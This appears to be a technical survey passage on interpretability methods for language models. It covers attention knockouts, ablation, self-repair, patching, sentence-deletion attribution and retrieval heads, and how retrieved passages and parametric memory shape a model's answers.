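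The theorem is about a toy task, not knockouts, but it may explain why Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first token usually hurts the answer, whatever that token is. It also fits Cunningham and Cirone's finding that models can depend on sinks that contribute little. A large fall in probability after blocking a sink is therefore poor evidence that the sink held information about the answer.

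### An ablation that keeps the sink

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed an ablation to address this problem. They gave six base models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without the negation. The 648 pairs came from 162 questions, each in four phrasings.

One paper disabled an attention layer by letting the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which was always a start-of-text marker. This is technically the same as knocking out attention to all the other tokens. The paper left the first token open because heads seem to attend to it by default when idle. A disabled head should then behave like an idle one, rather than in a way that never occurs in normal use.

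They also measured the share of attention that the last token gave to these two positions before the ablation. Averaged over all layers, heads and prompts, it ranged from 63.9% in OLMo-2 to 79.5% in Llama-3.1. In a head with an average share, the ablation would multiply the two remaining weights by only 1.3 to 1.6. The weights change much more in heads that attended mostly to other tokens, but the ablation is meant to disable those heads.

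In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on the negated prompts, while ablating layers around layer 17 increased it. Ablating every layer from a chosen layer onward raised accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These figures use the best starting layer for each model, so they may somewhat overstate the improvement. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some later heads promote answers such as "frog" simply because those words are associated with "amphibian".

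General damage probably doesn't explain the gains. Accuracy here means preferring the right answer to one wrong alternative, so random damage should push it towards 50%, not well above it. But the ablation closes all the links to other tokens at once, so it can't show which token an answer depended on. To find that out, an experimenter still has to block particular tokens, and can leave the first token unblocked, as Geva and colleagues did in their second experiment.

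### Two tokens that each suffice

A small fall is also ambiguous, because two tokens may supply the same information. The prompt about Eavan Boland, for example, names her in both the passage and the query. Suppose one head at the last token divides its attention equally between the two copies of "Boland", and both copies have the same value vector v.

| Blocked copy | Weight on the passage copy | Weight on the query copy | Head's output |
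|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | v |
| Query | 1 | 0 | v |
| Passage | 0 | 1 | v |
| Both | 0 | 0 | Depends on other tokens |

The head's whole output comes from the two copies, yet blocking either one changes nothing because the softmax moves its weight to the other. With value zeroing, the weights would stay at 0.5 and the output would shrink to half of v, so a large difference between the two methods could be a warning sign. In practice, the compensation would be less exact because the two vectors would differ and the head would also attend to other tokens.

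Two tokens can also duplicate each other when the model reads them through different links and combines the results later. In *Deneb-Vritra*, for example, a fine-tuned model chose between options that each had a name and a description, and it chose correctly for 90.3% of a sample of 320 questions. Blocking each option's marker from attending to the option's name in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.6%, and blocking it from attending to the description instead left accuracy at 88.4%. By themselves, these two results suggest that the model needs neither the name nor the description.

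The experimenters then moved each name onto another option's description, so that the name and the description pointed to different answers. The model chose the option with the right name 66.9% of the time. When they blocked the links from markers to names in layers 14 to 17, this fell to 16.2%. The model had been using the names, but it did not need them when names and descriptions agreed.

They also trained a version on examples with replaced or shuffled names, and it followed the name in only 11.2% of these conflicts. The route from the names was still there after this training, but the descriptions outweighed it. When they blocked the links to the descriptions in versions trained this way, the rate rose back to between 56% and 58%.

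Blocking the suspected tokens together is the most direct test for this kind of redundancy. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since even ten tokens have 1,023 possible groups. Experimenters therefore need to guess which tokens might duplicate each other, and repeated names are an obvious place to start.

### Later layers that compensate

Redundancy can also appear only after the intervention, when later layers change what they do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 32-layer Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts. They measured the importance of each attention layer in two ways:

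- The direct effect is how much the layer's output at the last token adds to the score of the model's top answer. They computed it by vocabulary projection.
- The total effect is how much that score changes in the final output when they replace the layer's output with one from another prompt and let the rest of the model run.

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. We might expect the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers after it.

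They identified two reasons. In some examples, a later attention layer added more than usual to the answer's score. When they ablated layer 18 on one prompt, for instance, layer 20 took over part of its role. The late MLPs, which often lower the score of the top answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer was no longer raising it. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. An attention layer that adds 1.0 to the score of "Seattle" would then appear to add only 0.3.

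Later attention layers did a larger share of the compensating when an early layer was ablated, while the MLPs did nearly all of it when layer 23 was ablated. It is unclear why models compensate. This model did so even though it was trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Some researchers had suspected that dropout was the cause.

These ablations replaced a whole attention output, whereas an attention knockout removes only some links. A wide window may also prevent some of the compensation. If an experimenter blocks attention to the subject in layers 14 to 22, layer 20 can't compensate for layer 18 by reading the subject directly. It could still read relay tokens, and the late MLPs could still compensate. A knockout will therefore tend to understate a link's contribution to the normal run, unless the disturbance from redistributed attention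 outweighs the compensation.

### Repair by rescaling

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the final score by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

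Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but the amount varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the right token scored higher without the head than with it.

Some of the repair doesn't require any later head or MLP to respond. Before a transformer computes its final scores, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to its length. If ablating a head changes this number to S′, the correct token's score changes by

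Δscore = (S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × Δdirect

where "score" is the original score of the correct token and Δdirect is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the score is 15, the head adds 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02 because the residual stream has become about 2% shorter. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the smaller divisor has amplified everything else that supported the answer.

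Removing the output of a head that favours the right token usually shortens the residual stream, because that output often points in a similar direction to those of other components that favour the token. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm divisor shrank for 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, and for all of them when they replaced it with zeros.

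On average, rescaling compensated for around 30% of a head's direct effect across many layers. The paper treats this as a rough guide because the ratios were often extreme and had to be capped between 0% and 100%. It also gives 30% as the share of self-repair that rescaling explains, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and self-repair restores 0.3, then 30% of the direct effect is 0.15, but 30% of the self-repair is 0.09.

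They recommend either avoiding replacement with zeros or holding the divisor at its normal value during the ablation. They also note that repair is usually incomplete, so an important component still tends to stand out. This helps an experimenter who only wants to know whether a component matters. It helps less with measuring how much the component matters, or with comparing two components that the model repairs to different degrees.

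### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

Activation patching and ablation could give conflicting results for the same component even if nothing in the model compensated. Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for a simplified model in which several components add to a total. The model gives answer A if the total is positive and answer B if it is negative.

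Let αᵢ(x) be how strongly component i is active on prompt x, and let βᵢ be the effect of one unit of that activity on the total. We want to test the component on a receiver prompt, and we have a second prompt, the donor, from which to copy. The two interventions change the receiver's total by

patching: βᵢ × ( αᵢ(donor) − αᵢ(receiver) )

ablation: −βᵢ × αᵢ(receiver)

Patching therefore measures a difference between two prompts, while ablation measures the component's level in one of them. Neither quantity limits the other. The simplest example has two components, with both β values equal to one.

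| Run | Component 1 | Component 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Receiver prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Receiver with component 1 patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Receiver with component 1 ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either component changes the answer, but ablating either one does not, so component 1 would seem decisive to someone who only patched and dispensable to someone who only ablated. Conversely, if a component adds −2 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but ablating it raises the total by 2.

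Khemais observed the first kind of disagreement in a small transformer trained on an artificial lookup task. Patching the output of one MLP changed the answer in 17 of 20 test pairs, yet after he ablated the weights that produce that output, the model still answered 57% of the affected type of query correctly. The formulas assume that removing one component leaves the others unchanged, but in real transformers the others often change. Across 39 ablations in his trained networks, the simplified model's predictions were generally worse when the components interacted more (rank correlation −0.83).

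His ablation edits the model's weights, whereas an attention knockout masks links during a single run, but the distinction still roughly applies to knockouts. Causal tracing depends on how a state differs between the clean and corrupted runs, while a knockout depends on what a link delivers in the normal run, so we shouldn't expect the two methods to give a component the same importance. A component can also matter under patching but not under ablation without any self-repair, as the table shows.

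### Blocking links that should not matter

An experimenter can test whether a fall comes from lost information or general disturbance by blocking an equal number of unrelated links in the same layers. If the answer's probability falls just as much, the original result is weak evidence that the chosen tokens inform the answer.

Floro and Benedetto (2026) used a similar design in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*. Their questions asked, for example, whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or a Caucasian American to speak on Feng Shui, with "either" as a third option. For each of 847 pairs of prompts, they measured how much more the model leaned towards choosing a person when one of the two belonged to the culture the question was about.

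In each model, they picked two or three heads and stopped the words for the associated person ("the Chinese person") from attending to "Feng Shui". This weakened the effect by 12% to 24% in four instruction-tuned models and by 9% to 17% in their base versions. As a control, they stopped the words for the other person from attending to "Feng Shui" in the same heads. This strengthened the effect by 5% to 6% in the instruction-tuned models. Each identity appeared equally often in both roles, so the two knockouts should have removed about the same number of links on average. If the first knockout had weakened the effect only by disturbing the model, we would expect the control to weaken it too.

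Floro and Benedetto also blocked the original links in randomly chosen heads from the same layers, drawing 100 sets for each instruction-tuned model. The average change was within 0.2% of zero, and none of the 400 sets matched the effect of the chosen heads. This shows that the effect is specific to those heads, but it is weaker evidence against a disturbance. They had selected the heads by their attention between identities and cultural items. Random heads may give these links little weight, so blocking them may redistribute little attention. The control with the other person avoids much of this problem because it uses the same heads, though a stricter control would match the links by attention weight as well as by number.

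*Deneb-Vritra* did not match its controls for the number of links blocked. Blocking the links from markers to names lowered the rate of following the name by about 51 points. Blocking the links from markers to descriptions raised the rate, as expected if the descriptions compete with the names. Blocking control links, such as those from markers to the question or to the text the question concerns, changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window. If anything, the mismatch makes this comparison more convincing, because the text takes up 38.5% of the tokens, far more than the names do, so the text control blocked many more links.

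The same study compared the chosen heads with random ones on two sets of options that had not been used to choose the heads. Ablating the 40 heads with the largest effects lowered the rate of following the name from 75.0% to 40.6%, while ablating five random sets of 40 lowered it to 70.0% on average. But ablating the chosen heads also reduced accuracy on the unaltered questions from 90.3% to 74.7%, while the random sets left it at 89.0%. Some of the effect on name-following may therefore come from broader damage, which comparing name-following alone between chosen and random heads would not have revealed.

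### Which queries to include

Many experimenters, including Geva and colleagues, use only queries that the model answered correctly beforehand. Zhou and colleagues applied this rule when they copied attention outputs from the positive prompts into the negated ones, looking for cases where the model first preferred the right answer and then switched. The middle layers again mattered most, as in their ablation.

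The models got only about half of the negated prompts right, so the rule would have excluded much of the data. For this experiment, Zhou and colleagues therefore collected several right and wrong answers to each prompt and compared the average score of the right answers with that of the wrong ones. The models were right much more often by this measure, and the result depended less on one particular word.

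Selecting only queries that the model answers correctly introduces its own bias. Accuracy starts at 100% and cannot rise, so even random noise will look harmful, especially where the model preferred the right answer by a narrow margin. Any control knockout should therefore use the same queries. Another option is to count the wrong answers that the knockout corrects as well as the correct answers it makes wrong, as *Back to the Question* did.

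Experimenters also need to know whether a result might be due to the particular queries they used. One common method is the bootstrap, in which they draw a new sample of the same size from the original queries, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, blocking attention to the names lowered the rate at which the model followed them by 55.6 points on held-out options (interval 48.1 to 63.1). It lowered accuracy on the unaltered questions by 0.3 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.2 to a gain of 1.6. The second interval limits how much loss of accuracy the experimenters could have missed.

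Without a confidence interval, a small change can be hard to interpret. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, for example, hiding the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on 250 items. With that many items, an accuracy of about 56% has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way, slightly more than the fall. Both conditions used the same items, so the comparison could be more precise than this margin suggests, depending on how many individual answers changed.

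The number of prompts can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. Floro and Benedetto used 847 pairs, but these involve only 66 cultural items, and two prompts about the same festival are likely to give similar results. They averaged the results for each item and ran their statistical tests on the 66 averages. This guards against chance in the choice of items, but it doesn't correct for a disturbed computation or a compensating layer, which could affect every item in the same direction.

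### Probability, log-probability and accuracy

The size of an effect also depends on what the experimenter measures. In the invented example below, a knockout affects three queries.

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 0.90 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.24 | 0.010 to 0.001 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.05 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.30 | 0.60 to 0.60 |
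| Change in probability | −40 points | −6 points | −0.9 points |
| Change in log-probability | −0.59 | −0.22 | −2.30 |
| Model's top answer | Stays right | Becomes wrong | Stays wrong |

Which query is most affected depends on the measure. Probability changes most in query 1, and log-probability (natural logarithm) changes most in query 3. Accuracy changes only in query 2, where the other two changes are modest.

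Accuracy measures what a user would notice, but it misses any change that doesn't alter the top answer. Log-probability can detect a path whose effect doesn't change the output, though an average over many queries may depend heavily on answers that were very unlikely to begin with. Geva and colleagues use the relative change in probability, which is exp(Δ) − 1, where Δ is the change in log-probability. For the three queries, this gives −44%, −20% and −90%. The relative change ranks individual falls in the same order as log-probability, but because no fall can exceed 100%, very unlikely answers have less influence on the average.

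None of these measures shows where the lost probability went. Suppose a knockout lowers "Seattle", the right answer, from 0.50 to 0.20 and "Portland" from 0.05 to 0.02, while "the" rises from 0.10 to 0.60. "Seattle" has lost 60% of its probability and is no longer the most likely next token. But it is still ten times as likely as "Portland", so the knockout seems to have removed information that a city name should come next, not information about which city. The logarithm of the ratio of the two cities' probabilities, which equals the difference between their scores before the softmax, would not change.

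Zhou and colleagues found a disagreement of this kind in real models. Accuracy on the negated prompts was between 45.2% and 57.6%, which looks like guessing. Yet adding "not" moved the score difference between the two answers in the right direction in 95.1% to 97.8% of pairs. The models were responding to the negation, but in about half of the cases the response was too weak to make the right answer score higher. The second measure counts a tiny shift as much as a large one, so it shows that the information had an effect, but not that the effect was big enough to be useful.

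An experimenter can report both kinds of measure rather than rely on one. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the logit of the option with the right name was higher than that of the option with the right description by a median of 12.2. With the links to the names knocked out, it was lower by 22.4. The model therefore did not follow the name less often just because a few close decisions changed.

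## Checks by removing text and by testing single attention heads

Wadhwa and colleagues concluded from token-level measurements that a supplied passage displaces parametric memory in LLaMA-2 and Phi-2. Their knockout did not block attention to a second copy of the subject, and their norms covered only the largest contributions. Other researchers have studied the question without isolating links between tokens, by deleting sentences from the passage, disabling whole attention heads, or giving the model a useless or false passage and recording its answer.

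### Deleting one sentence at a time

The simplest way to test whether an answer depends on a sentence is to delete the sentence. *Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases its ARC-JSD method on this idea.

1. The model answers the question with the full passage, and the experimenter saves the answer.
2. The experimenter deletes one sentence and has the model process the saved answer again. This gives a new probability distribution at each token of the answer.
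3. The experimenter compares the old and new distributions at each token using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, then adds up the results.
4. After repeating this for every sentence, the experimenter ranks the sentences by their totals.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions P and Q are from their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = Σ P(w) log₂( P(w) / M(w) ), summed over all tokens w

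The Jensen-Shannon divergence between P and Q is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common. Suppose "Dublin" and "Cork" are the only possible answers. If deleting a sentence lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If the probability falls only to 0.8, the divergence is 0.014 bits. The plain KL divergence between P and Q would be infinite if the deletion reduced a possible token's probability to zero.

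Deleting a sentence removes it from every layer and position, so no relay token can pass it on. But the divergence has no sign, so a sentence that made the answer less likely can score as high as one that supported it. Later words of the saved answer may also be easy to predict from earlier ones, even without the deleted sentence.

Li and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions with labels for the supporting sentences and counted how often the top-ranked sentence had such a label. They report an average improvement in accuracy of about 10.7% over earlier methods. (They also report a figure of up to 99.3%, but this is how often the model's answer was correct when the method had found the right sentence.)

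The method needs one run per sentence, plus the original run. The main alternative, ContextCite, deletes random groups of sentences 32 or 256 times and fits a linear model to the results. Passages in MuSiQue, the dataset with the longest passages, average 94 sentences, so ContextCite with 256 runs needs about 2.7 times as many runs. This fits the reported speedup of up to three times. Li and colleagues' formula for compute squares the ratio, giving 7.5, which can't be right if every run processes a passage of similar length. ContextCite with 32 runs takes less compute on these passages but is less accurate.

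They suggest that very low scores for every sentence, below 0.02 bits, mean that the model answered from memory or that the passage was irrelevant. Scores could also be this low because two sentences each supply enough information for the answer. In the Eavan Boland passage, deleting the sentence about Dublin leaves several references to Ireland. A model that knows her birthplace could also answer "Dublin" without the sentence, even if it copied the word from there when the sentence was present. Deletion therefore tests whether the model needed a sentence, and a model can use a sentence it doesn't need.

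### Which components respond to the deletion

To find the heads and MLPs involved, Li and colleagues projected each component's output onto the vocabulary, both with the top-ranked sentence in place and with it deleted. They ranked the components by the divergence between the two results. The highest-scoring heads were mostly in the upper layers, and the highest-scoring MLPs in the middle and upper layers.

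In Qwen2-1.5B, ablating the high-scoring components also reduced the method's accuracy the most. Masking the top ten heads changed the output by an average divergence of 2.23, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. This check is less decisive because the difference, 0.70, is slightly smaller than the reported spread for the random heads, 0.76.

An example from Li and colleagues suggests that a model can use both its memory and the passage to produce an answer. The passage mentions that mosquitoes have "a pair of wings", and the model answers that a mosquito has two wings. The probability of "two" rose sharply after the MLPs in the last two layers, which they interpret as a contribution from parametric knowledge. But an MLP can also amplify information that attention has already brought from the passage. Yan and Jia found the same ambiguity in questions with several answers.

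### Heads that read the passage and heads that recall

In *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) looked for separate attention heads for the two sources of an answer, the passage and the model's memory. Their main results concern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 1,024 heads. They used NQ-Swap, a set of real search questions whose passages contain a false answer in place of the true one. In a similar example from the paper, a passage describes the boxer Mike Tyson as a firefighter, so a model asked about his work can answer "firefighter" from the passage or "boxer" from memory.

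They traced the score of the answer backwards through the network, dividing it among the components that produced it, and credited each head with its positive share. They did this once for false answers taken from the passage and once for true answers given without a passage. They then ranked the heads by their credit in the first case minus their credit in the second. The top 100 are the in-context heads, and the bottom 100 are the parametric heads.

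Ablating 20 heads of the relevant type lowered performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the questions and the condition, while ablating random heads had little effect. The same heads also mattered on TriviaQA, a different set of questions. Choosing heads by attention weights alone worked less well, since ablating 100 heads chosen that way lowered performance about as much as ablating 20 in-context heads.

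Ablating the parametric heads slightly increased how often the model gave the passage's false answer. This suggests that, with the passage in the prompt, these heads had been making the model give the stored fact in some cases. Even this small effect is hard to reconcile with the claim that the last token relies solely on the passage.

Ablating the in-context heads, however, noticeably hurt answers given without a passage, apparently because some of these heads read the question. Kahardipraja and colleagues therefore distinguished task heads, whose credit comes mainly from the question's tokens, from retrieval heads, whose credit comes from the answer's tokens in the passage. Credit for reading the question peaked in the middle layers, and credit for reading the answer in later ones.

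They then used biographies of 4,255 people to test whether each kind of head could produce its expected behaviour in a new prompt. The table shows how much of the expected answer appeared in Llama's response.

| Heads | Intervention | Expected response | Random heads | Chosen heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Save outputs from a question and insert them after a biography with no question | The answer to the saved question | 18.00% | 94.75% |
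| Parametric | Save outputs from a statement about one person and insert them into a question about another | The first person's details | 6.68% | 38.84% |
| Retrieval | Increase attention to a poem title hidden in a biography | The poem title | 15.94% | 93.45% |

The weaker result for parametric heads may mean that they hold or carry only part of a stored fact. Geva and colleagues found that early MLPs supply much of the information about a subject, and Kahardipraja and colleagues did not study how their heads interact with MLPs.

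Finally, they trained a simple classifier on the retrieval heads to detect whether the first token of an answer came from the passage or from memory. Its AUROC was 0.95 for Llama, 0.98 for Mistral and 0.94 for Gemma 2. Using the same heads' attention, they located the source token in the passage 97%, 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. They trained the classifier on passages with false answers, so the model's answer showed which source it had followed. When the passage and memory both give "Dublin", the answer doesn't show the source and can't be used to check the classifier.

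### Heads that combine meaning without copying

A head can also use a passage without copying any word from it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) gives an example in which the model must infer the answer "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The relevant head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki" into the residual stream. Methods that identify heads by matching the attended token to the generated one would miss it.

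Their method, LOCOS, scores a head by what it adds to the answer's score. For source token j, this is

φⱼ = u · ( Aᵢⱼ vⱼ O )

where u is the answer's row in the output matrix and the vector in brackets is the token's attention contribution through that head. In an illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" a weight of 0.30 but adds almost nothing to the score of "Yuki". Another gives it only 0.08 and adds 1.3. A contribution norm would not settle which head matters either, since it ignores direction.

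The researchers then compare the sentence containing the evidence with the rest of the text. If the sentence has n of the N tokens, then

score = Σ φⱼ (inside the sentence) − n/(N−n) × Σ φⱼ (outside it)

averaged over the answer tokens in all the successful trials. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the sentence. A head that favours the answer equally from every position therefore scores zero.

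They disabled a head by replacing its query vector, which guides its attention, with an average one that didn't depend on the prompt. They used 800 new trials from NoLiMa, a test in which the model must answer a question using one relevant sentence hidden in a long text. The question shares few or no words with that sentence. The table shows how much Qwen3-8B's answers overlapped with the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. With no heads disabled, the score was 0.401.

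| How the researchers chose the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Matching tokens, using copying tasks | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Matching tokens, using NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling 50 heads chosen using attention weights instead of φⱼ, but with the same comparison between the sentence and the rest of the text, left it at 0.148. Much of the improvement over token matching therefore came from the comparison, and measuring what the heads write added to it. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention weights left a lower score (0.118) than disabling 20 LOCOS heads (0.369).

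Disabling heads that favour the answer will naturally make the answer less likely, so the test might seem circular. Gema and colleagues therefore disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which also made large contributions but mainly from outside the relevant sentence. Performance stayed near normal.

Disabling the 50 LOCOS heads in Qwen3-8B left simple arithmetic and recall of well-known facts intact, but cut accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, a test of reasoning over long texts. Disabling random heads changed these scores by at most 0.05. So Qwen3-8B can recall facts without the heads it needs to use a passage. This differs from the *Atlas* result, perhaps because the in-context heads in that study included some that read the question. But the recall questions given to Qwen3-8B came without a passage, so the experiment can't show what the recall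 route does when a passage also supplies the answer.

### A citation is not a record of the source

Many RAG systems ask the model to cite the passages it used. If models cited a passage only when they had drawn on it, citations would show whether an answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. The researchers gave the model questions with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one of the same structure, and told it to cite only information from the document. They used activation patching to measure how each component affected the model's preference for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop.

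They found many heads that each contributed weakly to citing, rather than one citation head. Restoring a single helpful head typically recovered 10% to 30% of the preference for citing, but corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. A head can therefore be necessary for citing but not sufficient, which fits their suggestion that several conditions must be met together.

One of these conditions seems to be a match between names. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", patching the vector at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The question was worded the same way in both runs, so attention must have brought information about the document to that position. This supports the earlier objection that the residual stream at the query's subject in the LLaMA-2 experiments may contain more than remembered facts, because that subject also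 came after the passage.

The vector at the answer was not among the strongest influences on the decision. A model could therefore recall "Kampala" and still cite the document because it mentions Uganda. Van Dort and Heuss show that this is possible, but they did not trace where the answer came from, so they cannot tell how often it happens.

Scaling the components' outputs nevertheless gave some control over citations. Multiplying the helpful components' outputs by 1.2 recovered over 90% of missing citations, while multiplying the necessary ones by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. On HotpotQA, where a question needs several documents, the same amplification raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, but the citations were still almost always wrong or incomplete.

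### Useless and false passages

A model's answers can show whether a passage suppresses knowledge that the model would otherwise use. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 distinct questions about well-known subjects, with 147 runs in each condition. In the runs with passages, the system prompt included an instruction to answer only from the context and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

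| Condition | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant search results | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passage, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0% | 100% |

The model declined to answer all 147 times when the passages were irrelevant, even though it could answer most of the questions without them. It also did slightly worse with relevant search results than with none. For example, it named Colin Kaepernick's team correctly without a passage, but declined to answer when the search results didn't contain the team's name.

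Fasolino concludes that context replaces parametric knowledge, but the instruction is enough to explain the result, because the model did what the prompt required. To tell these explanations apart, Fasolino would have needed to supply the irrelevant passages and let the model use other knowledge. Wadhwa and colleagues gave a similar instruction, which may have contributed to their result too.

Training also makes a large difference. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA questions that each could answer without help. When given a random document, the base model still answered 89.4% correctly and declined to answer 3.8%, while the instruction-tuned model answered 1.7% correctly and declined 97.6%. Two other tuned models answered more of such questions correctly, with Llama 4 at 38.8% and Qwen3-Next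 at 33.9%.

The LLaMA-2 and Phi-2 models were presumably base versions. If they behaved like base Gemma3, an irrelevant passage would not have stopped them from recalling facts, and the usefulness of the correct passages would better explain why the models relied on them.

Fasolino put the two sources in direct conflict by editing up to three of the retrieved passages to make them false, for example by changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Madrid. The second column of the table below covers only runs in which the model had been correct with the unedited passages, and the other columns cover all runs.

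| Passages changed | Correct answers lost | Answers containing the false detail | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The model lost the correct answer much more often than it adopted the false one, because it often declined to answer instead. Of the answers that contained the false detail, 57.6% also declined to commit. Treating every lost answer as a sign that the model accepted the passage would therefore exaggerate how often it did. The test still shows that false text can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise give, but the model was again instructed to use only that text.

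### Agreement and conflict with token-level tracing

These methods and the knockouts show the last token reading its answer in roughly the same layers. Heads that use the passage tend to lie in the middle and upper layers, and the retrieval heads in the *Atlas* acted mostly in later layers than the task heads. This resembles the relation-first order that Geva and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. LOCOS assumes that a head's output goes directly to the final scores, which favours heads in late layers, but activation patching also placed the important heads in the upper layers of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

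The agreement does not extend to individual heads. In Qwen3-8B, LOCOS and activation patching had only two of their ten highest-ranked heads in common. Gema and colleagues therefore treat the heads as a group whose members work together.

The effects also differ in size. Blocking the last token's attention to the answer in the passage lowered the answer's probability by at most a quarter in LLaMA-2 and Phi-2, if the June figures are right. Disabling 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced its NoLiMa score to zero, though it still answered some questions on MuSiQue and BABILong. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and measures differ. But disabling a head affects every token it attends to, including relay tokens, whereas blocking attention to a single token leaves the routes through relay tokens open.

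Tracing contributions also suggests that a model can use passages differently when it answers correctly than when it answers incorrectly. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, mapped the flow of information in LLaMA-3 8B Instruct for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each of three question sets. Information took shorter routes to incorrect answers, which depended more on a few tokens. When the passages mixed helpful and distracting text, incorrect answers tended to be influenced strongly by the passages and weakly by the question. These are correlations, and like Ferrando and Voita's method, the maps hold the attention weights fixed. Still, they suggest that results from correct, unambiguous passages may not apply to the messier text that search systems return.

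A knockout experiment on copying gives more direct evidence that supplied text and memory can mix. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens, but Not Without Attending to Their Context*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B-Base short prompts that introduced a person and then asked for the name. They stopped the tokens around the name from attending to it, but still let the last token attend to it directly. They set the blocked weights to zero after the softmax, so the block itself did not increase the remaining weights.

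In two of the five prompt templates, the model often gave a wrong name or none, even though the direct link was open. The last token's attention to the name had fallen in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored that attention to its normal strength, nearly all the answers identified the right person again. So the surrounding tokens had helped mainly by directing attention to the name. This complicates the study of relay tokens, because blocking a link into a relay token can change both what it passes on and what the last token reads from other tokens.

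Almost half of the answers in the experiment identified the right person in different words from those in the prompt. For example, when the prompt said "Orwell", the model sometimes answered "George". That name was not in the prompt, so it must have come from parametric memory, even though the task required only copying.
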